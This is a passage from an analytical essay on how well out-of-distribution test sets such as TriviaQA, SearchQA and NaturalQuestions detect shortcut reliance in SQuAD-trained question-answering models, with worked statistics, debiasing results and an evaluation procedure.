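They conclude that the datasets contain the same types of shortcut as SQuAD. Even the models trained on AdversarialQA and NewsQA relied significantly on three and four of the seven shortcuts, respectively.

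The two experiments are probably not independent. For TriviaQA, the 2024 paper reports an average gap of 9.0 points and an average score of 49.9% on the harder segments, and 9.0 / (49.9 + 9.0) is 15.28%, exactly the 2025 figure. The same calculation gives 3.17% for SQuAD, 2.77% for AdversarialQA and 3.23% for NaturalQuestions, all within 0.02 points of the figures in the 2025 table. Retraining is unlikely to reproduce four results that closely, so these figures most likely come from the earlier models, although the 2025 paper describes training new ones. If so, only the NewsQA and SearchQA results are new.

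This would also explain why the 2025 paper reports inconsistent average drops for RoBERTa-large, 3.17% here and 3.93% in the comparison of ten models. The lower figure would be an average over all seven shortcuts, including two that hardly affect the model, and the higher one an average over five.

### What the drop shows about the training dataset

Answer length accounts for 68% of TriviaQA's total, so it would be mostly wrong to conclude from the large drop that the dataset is full of shortcuts. The TriviaQA model scores about 65% when SQuAD's answer has at most four words and about 21% when it is longer. Trivia answers are mostly names and short phrases, so the model has presumably learned to return short spans, and exact match gives no credit for a short span inside a longer reference answer. Scoring the same predictions by F1 would show how many of them overlap the reference answer.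 Without answer length, the average gap is 3.4 points for the TriviaQA model and 1.4 for the SQuAD model, a real difference but well below a factor of five.

The relative drop also exaggerates the problem for a weak model. On distance, the TriviaQA and SQuAD models have nearly the same gap, 5.2 and 4.8 points. Because the TriviaQA model is much less accurate on SQuAD, its relative drop is 9.1%, compared with 5.5% for the SQuAD model.

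A small drop can be equally misleading. The AdversarialQA model has by far the smallest gap on distance of the four, but it scores 80.1% on far questions, where the SQuAD model scores 82.4%. Its gap is smaller because it trails the SQuAD model by even more on near questions, about five points. Mikula and colleagues see AdversarialQA as one of the most effective ways to reduce reliance, and by their measure it is, but the SQuAD model is still better for answering far questions in SQuAD's style.

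All these measurements use SQuAD's questions and thresholds tuned on SQuAD, so they would not detect a shortcut that exists only in SearchQA. The threshold calculation also needs the share of a dataset's own questions on which the shortcut works, which neither paper reports. To get it, an evaluator would have to run the heuristics directly on NewsQA or TriviaQA and count how often they work.

### TriviaQA as a training set and as a test set

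Shared shortcuts don't seem to explain why some datasets rank models badly, because the datasets that produce the most shortcut reliance in training are not consistently the worst tests. SearchQA fits the explanation, with the largest training drop and a poor ranking. But TriviaQA has almost as large a drop, and its ranking agrees with shortcut reliance better than any other dataset's. NaturalQuestions' ranking agrees worst, even though a model trained on it relies on shortcuts about as much as a SQuAD-trained model does.

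Štefánik and colleagues see no clear relation between a dataset's quality for training and its quality for testing. However, in 10 of the 15 pairs of datasets, the one with the smaller training drop is also the better test. Without TriviaQA, this holds for 9 of 10 pairs, but four of the five remaining drops are within 0.43 points of one another, so the count is weaker evidence than it seems. Six datasets are too few to settle the question, but TriviaQA alone is enough to show that shared shortcuts are not the whole explanation.

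TriviaQA's results as a training set and as a test set are largely compatible. Most of its training drop comes from a tendency to give short answers, which models learn from training on TriviaQA. The ten models in the comparison were trained on SQuAD, so they don't have that tendency. As a test set, TriviaQA may produce a ranking similar to the reliance ranking because it measures general ability, which it could do even if all of SQuAD's shortcuts worked on it.

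This would stop working if the comparison included a model that had gained robustness but lost some general accuracy. TriviaQA might rank that model too low, and readers could not predict the error from TriviaQA's agreement with the present ten models.

### Higher scores without less reliance

Debiasing methods are training methods meant to make that trade, and researchers usually judge them by their scores on other datasets. Mikula and colleagues checked whether these scores changed along with reliance on shortcuts. They applied three debiasing methods to BERT-base, which relied on shortcuts more than their other networks did, and used each method against six shortcuts, one at a time.

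Resampling repeats training examples from the smaller segment until both segments are equally common. Learned mixin trains the model together with a second model designed to rely on the shortcut, so that the main model gains less from learning it too.

Confidence regularisation trains a model to reproduce the answer probabilities of an ordinary SQuAD model, the teacher. It first flattens those probabilities on examples that are easy for a model built to rely on shortcuts, so the new model learns to be less certain on them.

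Here are the results when the target was distance. The accuracies are exact-match scores on SQuAD, taken at the nearer ends of the confidence intervals, and the last three columns are F1 scores.

| Training | Near questions | Far questions | Gap | AdversarialQA | NaturalQuestions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.3 | 70.7 | 8.6 | 29.8 | 67.8 | 46.1 |
| Resampling | 75.9 | 69.2 | 6.7 | 30.3 | 69.1 | 46.1 |
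| Learned mixin | 79.2 | 69.9 | 9.3 | 30.7 | 61.4 | 47.6 |
| Confidence regularisation | 81.3 | 71.6 | 9.7 | 31.2 | 75.3 | 45.6 |

Confidence regularisation raised F1 on NaturalQuestions by 7.5 points, but reliance on distance also rose, by 1.1. Anyone who judged the method by NaturalQuestions would have concluded that it had stopped the model relying on this shortcut. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the rise in reliance may be chance, but there is no sign that reliance fell.

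The accuracies on the two segments explain how this can happen. The regularised model improved on both near and far questions, but slightly more on the near ones, so the gap between them grew. Resampling was the only one of the three to shrink the gap, and it did so by losing accuracy on both segments.

The gain on NaturalQuestions probably has little to do with shortcuts. It appeared whichever of the six shortcuts the method targeted, and ranged from 3.9 to 7.5 points. Learning from a teacher's probabilities may help by itself, and these runs also took 20,000 to 30,000 updates to converge, compared with fewer than 10,000 for ordinary training. The experiments lack a control model that learns from the same teacher for just as long, without flattening the teacher's probabilities.

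Reliance on the targeted shortcut fell in 13 of the 18 combinations of method and target. Average F1 on the three other datasets rose in seven of those 13 and fell in six. The method predicts the change in F1 far better than the change in reliance does, since confidence regularisation raised average F1 for every target and learned mixin always lowered it.

The most extreme case is learned mixin aimed at answer length. It cut the gap between short and long answers from 12.5 points to 0.9, but F1 on NaturalQuestions fell by 19.7 points. Human annotators have a gap of 13.6 points, so a gap near zero was not a sensible goal. The gap shrank mostly because the model lost around ten points on short answers, while its score on long ones rose only from 69.0% to at most about 71%. This damage showed up in the NaturalQuestions result but counted as an improvement on the reliance measure.

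Reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut can also increase its reliance on another. Using learned mixin against entity match cut that gap from 2.5 points to zero but widened the gap on distance by 3.8 points.

Mikula and colleagues conclude that when debiasing improves OOD scores, reduced reliance on shortcuts may not be the reason. Their data support this well. They also suggest that shared shortcuts explain the mismatch between OOD scores and reliance on shortcuts. The evidence for this is weaker, because a change in overall accuracy would produce most of the same numbers.

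### Section markers and citation marks

Shared shortcuts may not explain why SearchQA and NaturalQuestions rank the ten models so differently from the reliance measure. Štefánik and colleagues looked for other explanations in dataset size, passage length and format. They noticed that SearchQA's passages contain markers between sections and that NaturalQuestions' passages contain references such as citation marks. They hypothesize that such text does little harm in training but dominates a test, so the scores mostly reflect how well a model handles the format.

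The researchers report no experiment that changes the format, so this explanation remains a guess that fits the pattern. An explanation that fits would be fairly easy to find. A feature that occurs at random in two of the six datasets has a 1 in 15 chance of occurring in exactly the two worst, and the researchers considered several features. The one they settled on is really two different features, markers in one dataset and references in the other.

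A single weakness can hardly explain both rankings either, because the rankings don't resemble each other. If weaknesses did explain them, coping with section markers and coping with citation marks would have to be separate skills.

Adding the markers and references to SQuAD would be a better test than removing them from the other two datasets, because nothing else would change:

- Insert SearchQA's markers into the SQuAD validation passages, leaving every question and answer as it is, and score the ten models.
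- Do the same with numbered citation marks after the sentences.
- As a control, insert an equal amount of ordinary text at the same places.

If the hypothesis is right, adding markers to SQuAD should make its ranking of models more similar to SearchQA's, and the control should not change the ranking.

TriviaQA provides another way to check whether markers distort model rankings, without editing any data. The version that Fisch and colleagues prepared for the MRQA competition has the same kind of markers as SearchQA, while Štefánik and colleagues link to the original release. If markers distort rankings, the ranking on the competition version should agree with the ranking by shortcut reliance much less than the ranking on the original does.

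A negative result would leave SearchQA's long passages and the lack of short reference answers in the linked version of NaturalQuestions as possible explanations. Both could produce a ranking that might be mistaken for a ranking by robustness, though neither involves shortcuts.

### Benchmarks in which the harmful correlation stays the same

The same problem occurs in image classification, where it has been described more generally. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* calls a benchmark misspecified if the spurious correlation does not shift in its new data in a way that would harm a model relying on it. A model can use every correlation in its training data and still do well on such a benchmark.

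Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates this with a model trained to detect collapsed lungs from X-rays. Many of the patients already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and the model had learned to look for the tube. Testing the model on X-rays from a second hospital would not reveal this problem if its patients also had tubes. The test would need X-rays of untreated patients, who are the ones who need the diagnosis.

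*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a 2024 workshop paper by Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, describes in general terms how much a spurious correlation must change for a dataset not to reward reliance on it. The correlation has to reverse in the new data, or its signal has to become sufficiently weak relative to the noise.

A small example, which is not the papers' own theorem, quantifies "sufficiently". Let the correct label y be +1 or −1. In every dataset, a sound feature equals y plus random noise with standard deviation 1. In training, a spurious feature also equals y plus noise with standard deviation 1, and the two features' noise is independent. In the new dataset, the spurious feature equals αy plus noise with standard deviation γ.

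A robust classifier uses the sound feature alone, and its accuracy is always Φ(1), or 84%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A classifier that adds the two features together does better in training, with Φ(2/√2), or 92%. On the new data its accuracy is

Φ((1 + α) / √(1 + γ²)),

so the new dataset ranks the robust classifier first only if

1 + α < √(1 + γ²).

With the noise unchanged (γ = 1), this means that α must be below √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

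| Strength of the spurious correlation in the new data (α) | Robust classifier | Classifier using both features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 84% | 92% |
| 0.7 | 84% | 89% |
| 0.41 | 84% | 84% |
| 0 (gone) | 84% | 76% |
| −0.5 (reversed) | 84% | 64% |

A spurious correlation that loses 30% of its strength still helps. It has to lose almost 60% before relying on it does more harm than good. If α stays at 1 and only the noise grows, the noise has to increase by a factor of more than 1.7 before that happens. As with the 73% threshold, a new dataset can differ from SQuAD, and even weaken its shortcuts, without differing enough to change which model does better.

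In the example with α = 0, putting more weight on the spurious feature, up to equal weight, raises accuracy in training and lowers it on the new data. Models that differ in this weight would therefore form a downward line when OOD accuracy is plotted against in-domain accuracy. The misspecification paper treats a strong upward line as a warning that the OOD dataset may not penalize reliance on shortcuts. It found such a line in most of the popular OOD datasets it audited.

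The resulting advice, listed by Stanford HAI, begins with preferring benchmarks that don't show the upward line. This advice needs care in question answering. Of the five OOD datasets in the SQuAD comparison, only SearchQA and NaturalQuestions lack a clear line, and their rankings agree least with shortcut reliance. According to the theory, the line disappears when a dataset exposes reliance on spurious features, but unusual formatting or faulty scoring can also scatter the points. A missing line is therefore only a reason to examine a dataset more closely.

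The audited datasets, which include one set of online comments, come from DomainBed and WILDS, two collections of mainly images. Nobody has applied the formal conditions to SQuAD and its usual test sets. That would be harder because the theory covers predicting a label, while a SQuAD model chooses a span of text.

### Failures hidden in an average

A dataset can also rank models wrongly when it contains questions that expose a shortcut, because the questions where the shortcut works can outnumber them. Suppose the shortcut from the opening calculation works on 80% of the questions in a new dataset. The shortcut model then scores 84% overall, four points above the robust model, even though it scores 40% on the other 20% of questions, forty points below the robust model.

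Salaudeen and colleagues built a method called OODSelect to find such groups of examples when nobody knows what the shortcut is. It works as follows:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same in-domain data.
2. Record for every model and every OOD example whether the model got it right.
3. Fix a subset size, and search for the subset on which accuracy has the lowest correlation with in-domain accuracy. The search gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually, since trying every subset is impossible.
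4. Check the correlation on models that played no part in the search.

The table shows the largest subset for which the correlation was −0.3 or lower, so that better in-domain models tended to do worse.

| Dataset | Task | OOD examples | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Any finding, or none | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
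| Camelyon, hospital 5 | Tumour or normal tissue | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | Objects in photographs | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon, hospital 4 | Tumour or normal tissue | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | Animals in camera-trap pictures | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | Objects in various art styles | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the full OOD set, which most researchers would take as reassuring, but −0.60 over the 55,000 selected images. The PACS data showed very little sign of such a reversal.

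A search for negative correlations will tend to produce some, so the controls are important. The result held on models outside the search, though it was weaker when those came from entirely different families of network. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. Subsets of the examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the selected examples are not just the hardest ones. Some of the selected subsets also make sense to a person. The selected camera-trap pictures include partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the excluded ones look more like the training data, with the animal centred in daylight.

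Salaudeen and colleagues interpret these subsets as evidence of spurious correlations, but wrong labels could produce some of the same pattern. If an example is mislabeled and there are only two classes, a model is marked correct when it makes a mistake, so weaker models do better. Labels can hardly be wrong for 77% of a dataset, and the near-zero correlation on the most-missed examples is evidence against this explanation, but wrong labels may contribute to the pattern in the smaller subsets.

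That objection would be serious for question answering. TriviaQA questions with faulty reference answers, such as the one that accepts only "half" for *Half a Sixpence*, would be among the first OODSelect picked. Someone would have to read a sample of a TriviaQA or SearchQA subset and check the reference answers before calling the subset a shortcut failure.

The method would transfer easily, because the search only needs each prediction marked right or wrong, and exact match does that. The main obstacle is the number of models needed. Salaudeen and colleagues used 710 models for their one text dataset and up to 4,200 for images, so ten would be far too few. A good place to start would be the more than 350 question-answering models that Awadalla and colleagues scored on 16 datasets (SQuAD and 15 others), if the models' individual predictions are still available.

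It is unclear whether the search would find anything. Distance, the best-documented shortcut in SQuAD, does not show the inverse pattern among the ten models, since the stronger ones are also more accurate on far questions. But all ten are conventional networks fine-tuned in much the same way. Salaudeen and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers found correlations other than the usual strong positive one only after including a more diverse set of models.

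## Choosing and checking test datasets for a new evaluation

Researchers often test a question-answering model on whatever datasets earlier papers used. Štefánik and colleagues did this deliberately, to examine the habit. Someone starting a new evaluation can do better by first deciding which failure would hurt the model's users, then looking for questions that expose it.

### A working procedure

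1. Describe the failure of concern in terms of the questions and texts that the model will meet in use. "Poor generalisation" is too vague to test, but "misses answers that are far from the question's words" is specific enough.
2. List the shortcuts that researchers have documented for the training dataset. For SQuAD, distance has the best evidence, and keyword match and entity match have some.
3. Run each heuristic on every candidate dataset's own questions, and record how often the shortcut fails there.
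4. Keep a dataset if the shortcut fails on a large share of its questions. If the share is small but the dataset is big, keep it for the segment where the shortcut fails, provided that this segment has at least several hundred questions.
5. Read about a hundred examples in the exact version that the models will receive. Check that short reference answers exist and are correct, that they are about as long as the ones in the training data, and that the passages contain no unusual markers. If they do, score the models with and without the markers.
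6. Score every model on every test that remains, and on the in-domain test too.
7. Report each dataset separately, with an interval for the difference between the leading models.
8. Make the choice, then repeat it with one dataset left out at a time, and state whether it changes.

The third step can go wrong in datasets such as TriviaQA, where the answer string may occur in several places. A heuristic that measures from the nearest occurrence will class the question as near even if the sentence that answers it is far away. The step is impossible in the version of NaturalQuestions that the Štefánik paper links to, because that version has no short answers.

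### An invented example

A city archive wants a model that finds answers in old council minutes. Staff find that in half of 200 questions from the public, the answer is more than seven words from the nearest word that also appears in the question, compared with 16% in SQuAD. They are choosing between two SQuAD-trained models, P, which is an ordinary one, and Q, whose developers trained it to rely less on this distance.

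The evaluator drops the first of the four candidate datasets, which consists of encyclopaedia articles, because only 150 of its 1,000 questions are far. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the other three and on SQuAD. The last column weights near and far questions equally, to imitate the archive's mix.

| Test | Questions | Share far | P, near / far | Q, near / far | Q's lead, all questions | Q's lead, half far |
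|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD validation set | 10,570 | 16% | 90 / 74 | 86 / 82 | −2.1 | +2.0 ± 1.1 |
| News | 2,500 | 40% | 66 / 48 | 64 / 57 | +2.4 | +3.5 ± 1.8 |
| Forum posts | 5,000 | 20% | 75 / 58 | 72 / 66 | −0.8 | +2.5 ± 1.6 |
| Web snippets | 2,000 | 45% | 48 / 32 | 40 / 29 | −5.8 | −5.5 ± 2.0 |
| Web snippets, markers removed | 2,000 | 45% | 50 / 38 | 49 / 42 | +1.3 | +1.5 ± 1.9 |

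As in the NewsQA comparison, the intervals depend on m, the number of questions that only one model got right. The standard error of a lead on n questions is about √m / n. Suppose that m is 270 among the 1,500 near questions on news and 230 among the 1,000 far ones. The standard errors are then 1.10 and 1.52 points, and the equally weighted lead has a standard error of

½ × √(1.10² + 1.52²) = 0.94 points,

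which gives an interval of ±1.8.

On the ordinary scores, P wins three of the four tests: SQuAD, forum posts and web snippets. It wins on SQuAD and forum posts because the large majority of their questions are near, and it loses on both when far questions make up half of the total. Its win on web snippets disappears when the evaluator removes the section markers. Council minutes don't have such markers, so the score without them is the relevant one.

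Q leads by an average of 2.5 points on the three out-of-distribution tests with the cleaned snippets. The lead is 2.0 points without news, 2.5 without forum posts and 3.0 without web snippets, so the choice of Q doesn't depend on any one dataset. It doesn't depend much on the staff's estimate either, because Q stays ahead on all four tests as long as more than a third of the archive's questions are far.

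If the evaluator had left the markers in, Q's average lead would have been 0.2 points, and leaving out either news or forum posts would have changed the choice to P.

The archive should probably also score both models on its own 200 questions. But if there were 40 questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, the confidence interval for the difference in accuracy would be about ±6 points, too wide to confirm a lead of this size.

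### Why unfamiliar and difficult datasets are not enough

An evaluator could choose datasets that differ from the training data and on which models perform poorly, instead of looking for particular shortcuts. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, turned this idea into a protocol and used it to build BOSS, a suite of 20 datasets for five language tasks. They took at most one dataset from each source of text and discarded candidates whose texts were too similar in meaning to the training data. Among the rest, they preferred those on which a model trained in-domain lost the most accuracy.

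They measured similarity with SimCSE, a network that gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. They averaged the vectors over each dataset and compared the averages on a scale where identical datasets score 100. To measure difficulty, they trained a T5 model on SQuAD and tested it on every candidate. The last column below adds the agreement with shortcut reliance, based on Štefánik and colleagues' rankings.

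| Dataset | Similarity to SQuAD | F1 of a SQuAD-trained model | In BOSS | Tau with shortcut reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | 69.2 | 37.5 | Yes | 0.25 |
| AdversarialQA | 96.3 | 51.2 | Yes | 0.76 |
| NewsQA | 52.0 | 63.8 | Yes | 0.75 |
| NaturalQuestions | 73.5 | 64.5 | No | 0.09 |
| TriviaQA | 75.7 | 73.2 | No | 0.81 |
| HotpotQA | 73.0 | 74.1 | No | – |
| SquadShifts | 42.8 | 89.0 | No | – |

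The protocol selected SearchQA, one of the two datasets that track shortcut reliance worst, and rejected TriviaQA, which has the highest tau. Among the five datasets that have both figures, the one with the larger loss of accuracy had the higher tau in only 4 of the 10 possible pairs. The one with the lower similarity also had the higher tau in only 4. Neither criterion shows any sign of working for this purpose, though five datasets are too few to prove much and the two teams did not always use the same versions.

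The reason is clearest for similarity. For question answering, Yuan and colleagues gave SimCSE only the passages, so their measure leaves out the questions and the positions of the answers. A shortcut depends on how the passage, question and answer are related. If someone replaced every question in SQuAD with one whose words appear far from the answer in the passage, the distance shortcut would stop working, but the similarity to SQuAD would still be 100. Conversely, SquadShifts has the lowest similarity to SQuAD of all the candidates, but its questions were collected the same way, and the SQuAD-trained model still reached 89.0% F1 on it.

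Accuracy can fall for many reasons even when a shortcut still works. For example, giving half of SQuAD's questions wrong reference answers would cut every model's score roughly in half without making any question harder for a model that relies on distance. A large average loss also doesn't show which models lose more than others, and the ranking depends on those differences.

The protocol also required judgement. Yuan and colleagues kept AdversarialQA despite a similarity of 96.3, because its writers had set out to defeat models. They excluded NaturalQuestions as too similar at 73.5 but accepted SearchQA at 69.2, and they gave no cut-off. They listed TriviaQA's source as Wikipedia, the same as SQuAD's, although the converted version they used consists of web pages. None of this makes BOSS a bad suite for its own purpose, which was to provide tests that differ clearly from the training data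 and stay difficult for some years, but it wasn't designed to find shortcuts.

### Requirements for a test of shortcut reliance

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) examines eight benchmarks, six of images and two of text, that researchers use to compare methods for reducing a model's reliance on spurious features. Each benchmark divides its examples into groups, and a method's score is its accuracy on the group where it does worst. In Waterbirds, for example, the background usually indicates whether a bird is a water bird or a land bird, and the difficult groups are water birds on land and land birds on water.

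The benchmarks disagreed badly. In results that another team had published for 22 methods, the best method on Waterbirds was the second-worst on NICO++, another image benchmark, and the two sets of scores were negatively correlated. Bell and colleagues therefore proposed three requirements:

- ERM failure: ordinary training, which minimises the average error (empirical risk minimisation, or ERM), must produce a model that does clearly worse on some groups than on others.
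- Discriminative power: different methods must get different scores on their worst group.
- Convergent validity: the benchmark must agree most with other benchmarks in which the spurious feature causes a similar amount of difficulty.

For the last requirement they needed a measure of that difficulty. They trained one model in the ordinary way and another with extra weight on the small groups, then compared how probable each model made the correct labels in the worst group:

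K = log [P(correct labels | reweighted model) / P(correct labels | ordinary model)].

A high K means that much of the task's difficulty comes from the spurious feature. The ImageNetBG benchmark met none of the requirements. An ordinary model's accuracy across ImageNetBG's groups had a standard deviation of only 0.65 points, compared with 12.65 on Waterbirds. MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, met the first two requirements but not the third.

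Bell and colleagues advise practitioners to compute K for their own data and choose the method that does best on the benchmark with the closest K. They tried this on eight datasets and report that it gave the best result on five, including one tie. The gains were mostly small, and on one dataset following the advice lowered worst-group accuracy by almost 8 points. Worst-group accuracy averaged over the eight datasets was 71.8% when choosing by the closest benchmark, 71.5% when choosing by the average of all benchmarks, and 72.3% when choosing by the average of only the valid benchmarks. Their results are therefore somewhat better evidence for discarding invalid benchmarks than for relying on the most similar one.

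In question answering, near and far questions can serve as the groups. A candidate dataset meets the first requirement if an ordinary SQuAD model does clearly worse on its far questions, and the second if models differ on those questions by more than sampling error. SQuAD's own validation set meets both requirements when questions are grouped by distance, but fails the first when they are grouped by answer position, because Mikula and colleagues measured no gap in any model. An evaluator should also compare the models' gap with the human gap. Computing K takes two training runs, so it can't be done with a downloaded model alone. Matching the share of far questions to the intended use, as the archive did, follows the same idea and takes little work.

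### One informed dataset or many

Štefánik and colleagues argue that an informed choice of one dataset can be as good as a large collection. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* recommends several, because agreement between two test sets depended on the model in its experiments. Every model fine-tuned for the paper also did badly on at least one test set. A 30-billion-parameter OPT model reached 86.0% on one test set but only 49.7%, which is chance level, on another.

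These recommendations suit different purposes. An evaluator concerned about a specific failure should rely on the dataset or segment that exposes it. Someone who wants to claim that a model generalises well needs many datasets, because any one of them might miss an important weakness. An average across datasets can hide a chance-level score on one of them, so the separate results are more useful than the mean.

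The first approach is difficult because it requires knowing in advance which dataset is the right one. Štefánik and colleagues learned that TriviaQA had the highest tau only after measuring shortcut reliance in all ten models. Anyone who has done that can rank the models by reliance directly and doesn't need TriviaQA to approximate the ranking. Choosing a dataset by how often the shortcut fails on its questions is safer than relying on a correlation from someone else's sample of models.

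For most evaluations, I would combine the two approaches, ranking models on one or two tests chosen for the known failure and using a few others to look for unexpected results.

### Current language models

The procedure so far is meant for a model trained on SQuAD. Most people now use general-purpose language models to answer questions. These models have seldom learned the task from SQuAD alone, and their training data may include all of these datasets. SQuAD's validation questions, for example, have been public since 2016.

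The meaning of "out-of-distribution" is unclear when a model's training data are unknown, because nobody can tell whether a dataset is new to the model. Yuan and colleagues noted this in 2023, and considered text published after a model's training data were collected to be the only confirmed shift. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* tried two tests for earlier exposure on its models, but in most cases the results were inconclusive.

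Splitting questions by shortcut still works, because it requires only the questions and the model's answers. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) did this in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* with eight language models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7. Their main task was judging whether one sentence follows from another. In MNLI (also called MultiNLI), the usual dataset for this task, words such as "not" and "never" in the second sentence often signal that it contradicts the first.

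They removed all nouns from the sentences and calculated how much of its above-chance accuracy each model kept:

R = 100 × (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (normal accuracy − chance).

With three possible answers, a model that fell from 90% to 68% would have an R of 61%. The models that answered directly had an R of 36% to 70% on MNLI but 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose writers had tried to write items that models would get wrong. Memorisation might explain the difference, if the models recognised MNLI's sentences even without the nouns. To rule this out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new items from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Some imitated MNLI's style, and others avoided its best-known cues.

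All eight models kept more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style items (50% to 75%) than on the items without cues (37% to 57%). The researchers also split the MNLI-style items with a simple classifier that saw only the second sentence. When the nouns were removed, the models' accuracy fell 11 to 28 points less on the items this classifier got right than on the rest, and the 95% interval for this difference excluded zero for seven of the eight models. Whether a model had probably seen a text in training made no consistent difference.

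This is good evidence that current models can use the cues, but weaker evidence that they rely on them when they have the whole text. The closest equivalent to the SQuAD gap is the difference on intact items, where the models scored 98% to 100% in MNLI's style and 93% to 98% without cues. Every model did better with the cues, by 0.8 to 5.0 points, but with 168 and 148 items these differences are only a handful of answers, and the two kinds of item also differ in length. When scores are this close to 100%, an evaluator needs a larger test, with almost 600 questions in each segment for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 98% to 95%.

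General-purpose models can also answer from memory without reading the passage, a shortcut that matters much less for a small SQuAD model. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested this on BioASQ, a set of biomedical yes/no questions with evidence passages. They used AUC, the chance that a model rates a random "yes" question as more likely to be "yes" than a random "no" question. Without the passages, the models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance AUC.

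Memorized answers may also explain an older result on SearchQA. Yuan and colleagues found that OpenAI's text-davinci-003, given no examples, scored 63.7% F1 on it, compared with 37.5% for a T5 model trained on SQuAD. But the T5 model was 9 points ahead on SQuAD and NewsQA. SearchQA's questions come from a quiz show, so a model trained on much of the web may have already learned the answers.

One way to control for what a model already knows is to score it once without the passages and set aside the questions it still gets right. Another is to use invented facts. *MemoReason* (2026) pairs real documents with fictitious ones built from the same templates, so the structure of the text and the logic of the questions stay the same. A gap in scores between the two versions then reflects the model's familiarity with the people and places named.

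The list of shortcuts also has to change with the model. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters and found that those that reason at length before answering had almost no preference for information in certain positions. But reasoning doesn't remove every shortcut. Grok 4.7 also reasons before it answers, and on Talman and Chatzikyriakidis' new items it lost 22.7 points less where the simple classifier had been right.

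Where the training data are unknown, an evaluator can also measure a suspected shortcut by editing it. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, had a second model rewrite each text so that only the shortcut changed, such as the pronouns in a biography when the task is to identify the person's occupation. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the tested model gives to the same label before and after the edit, the shift is

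logit(p₁) − logit(p₂),

and its average over many texts estimates the strength of the shortcut, without any correct labels. Matton and colleagues worked with text classification, but the same comparison should carry over to reading. With passages edited to lengthen the distance, for example, an evaluator could record how far the probability of the original answer falls. The method works only for a shortcut that someone already suspects, and it depends on the second model changing nothing else.
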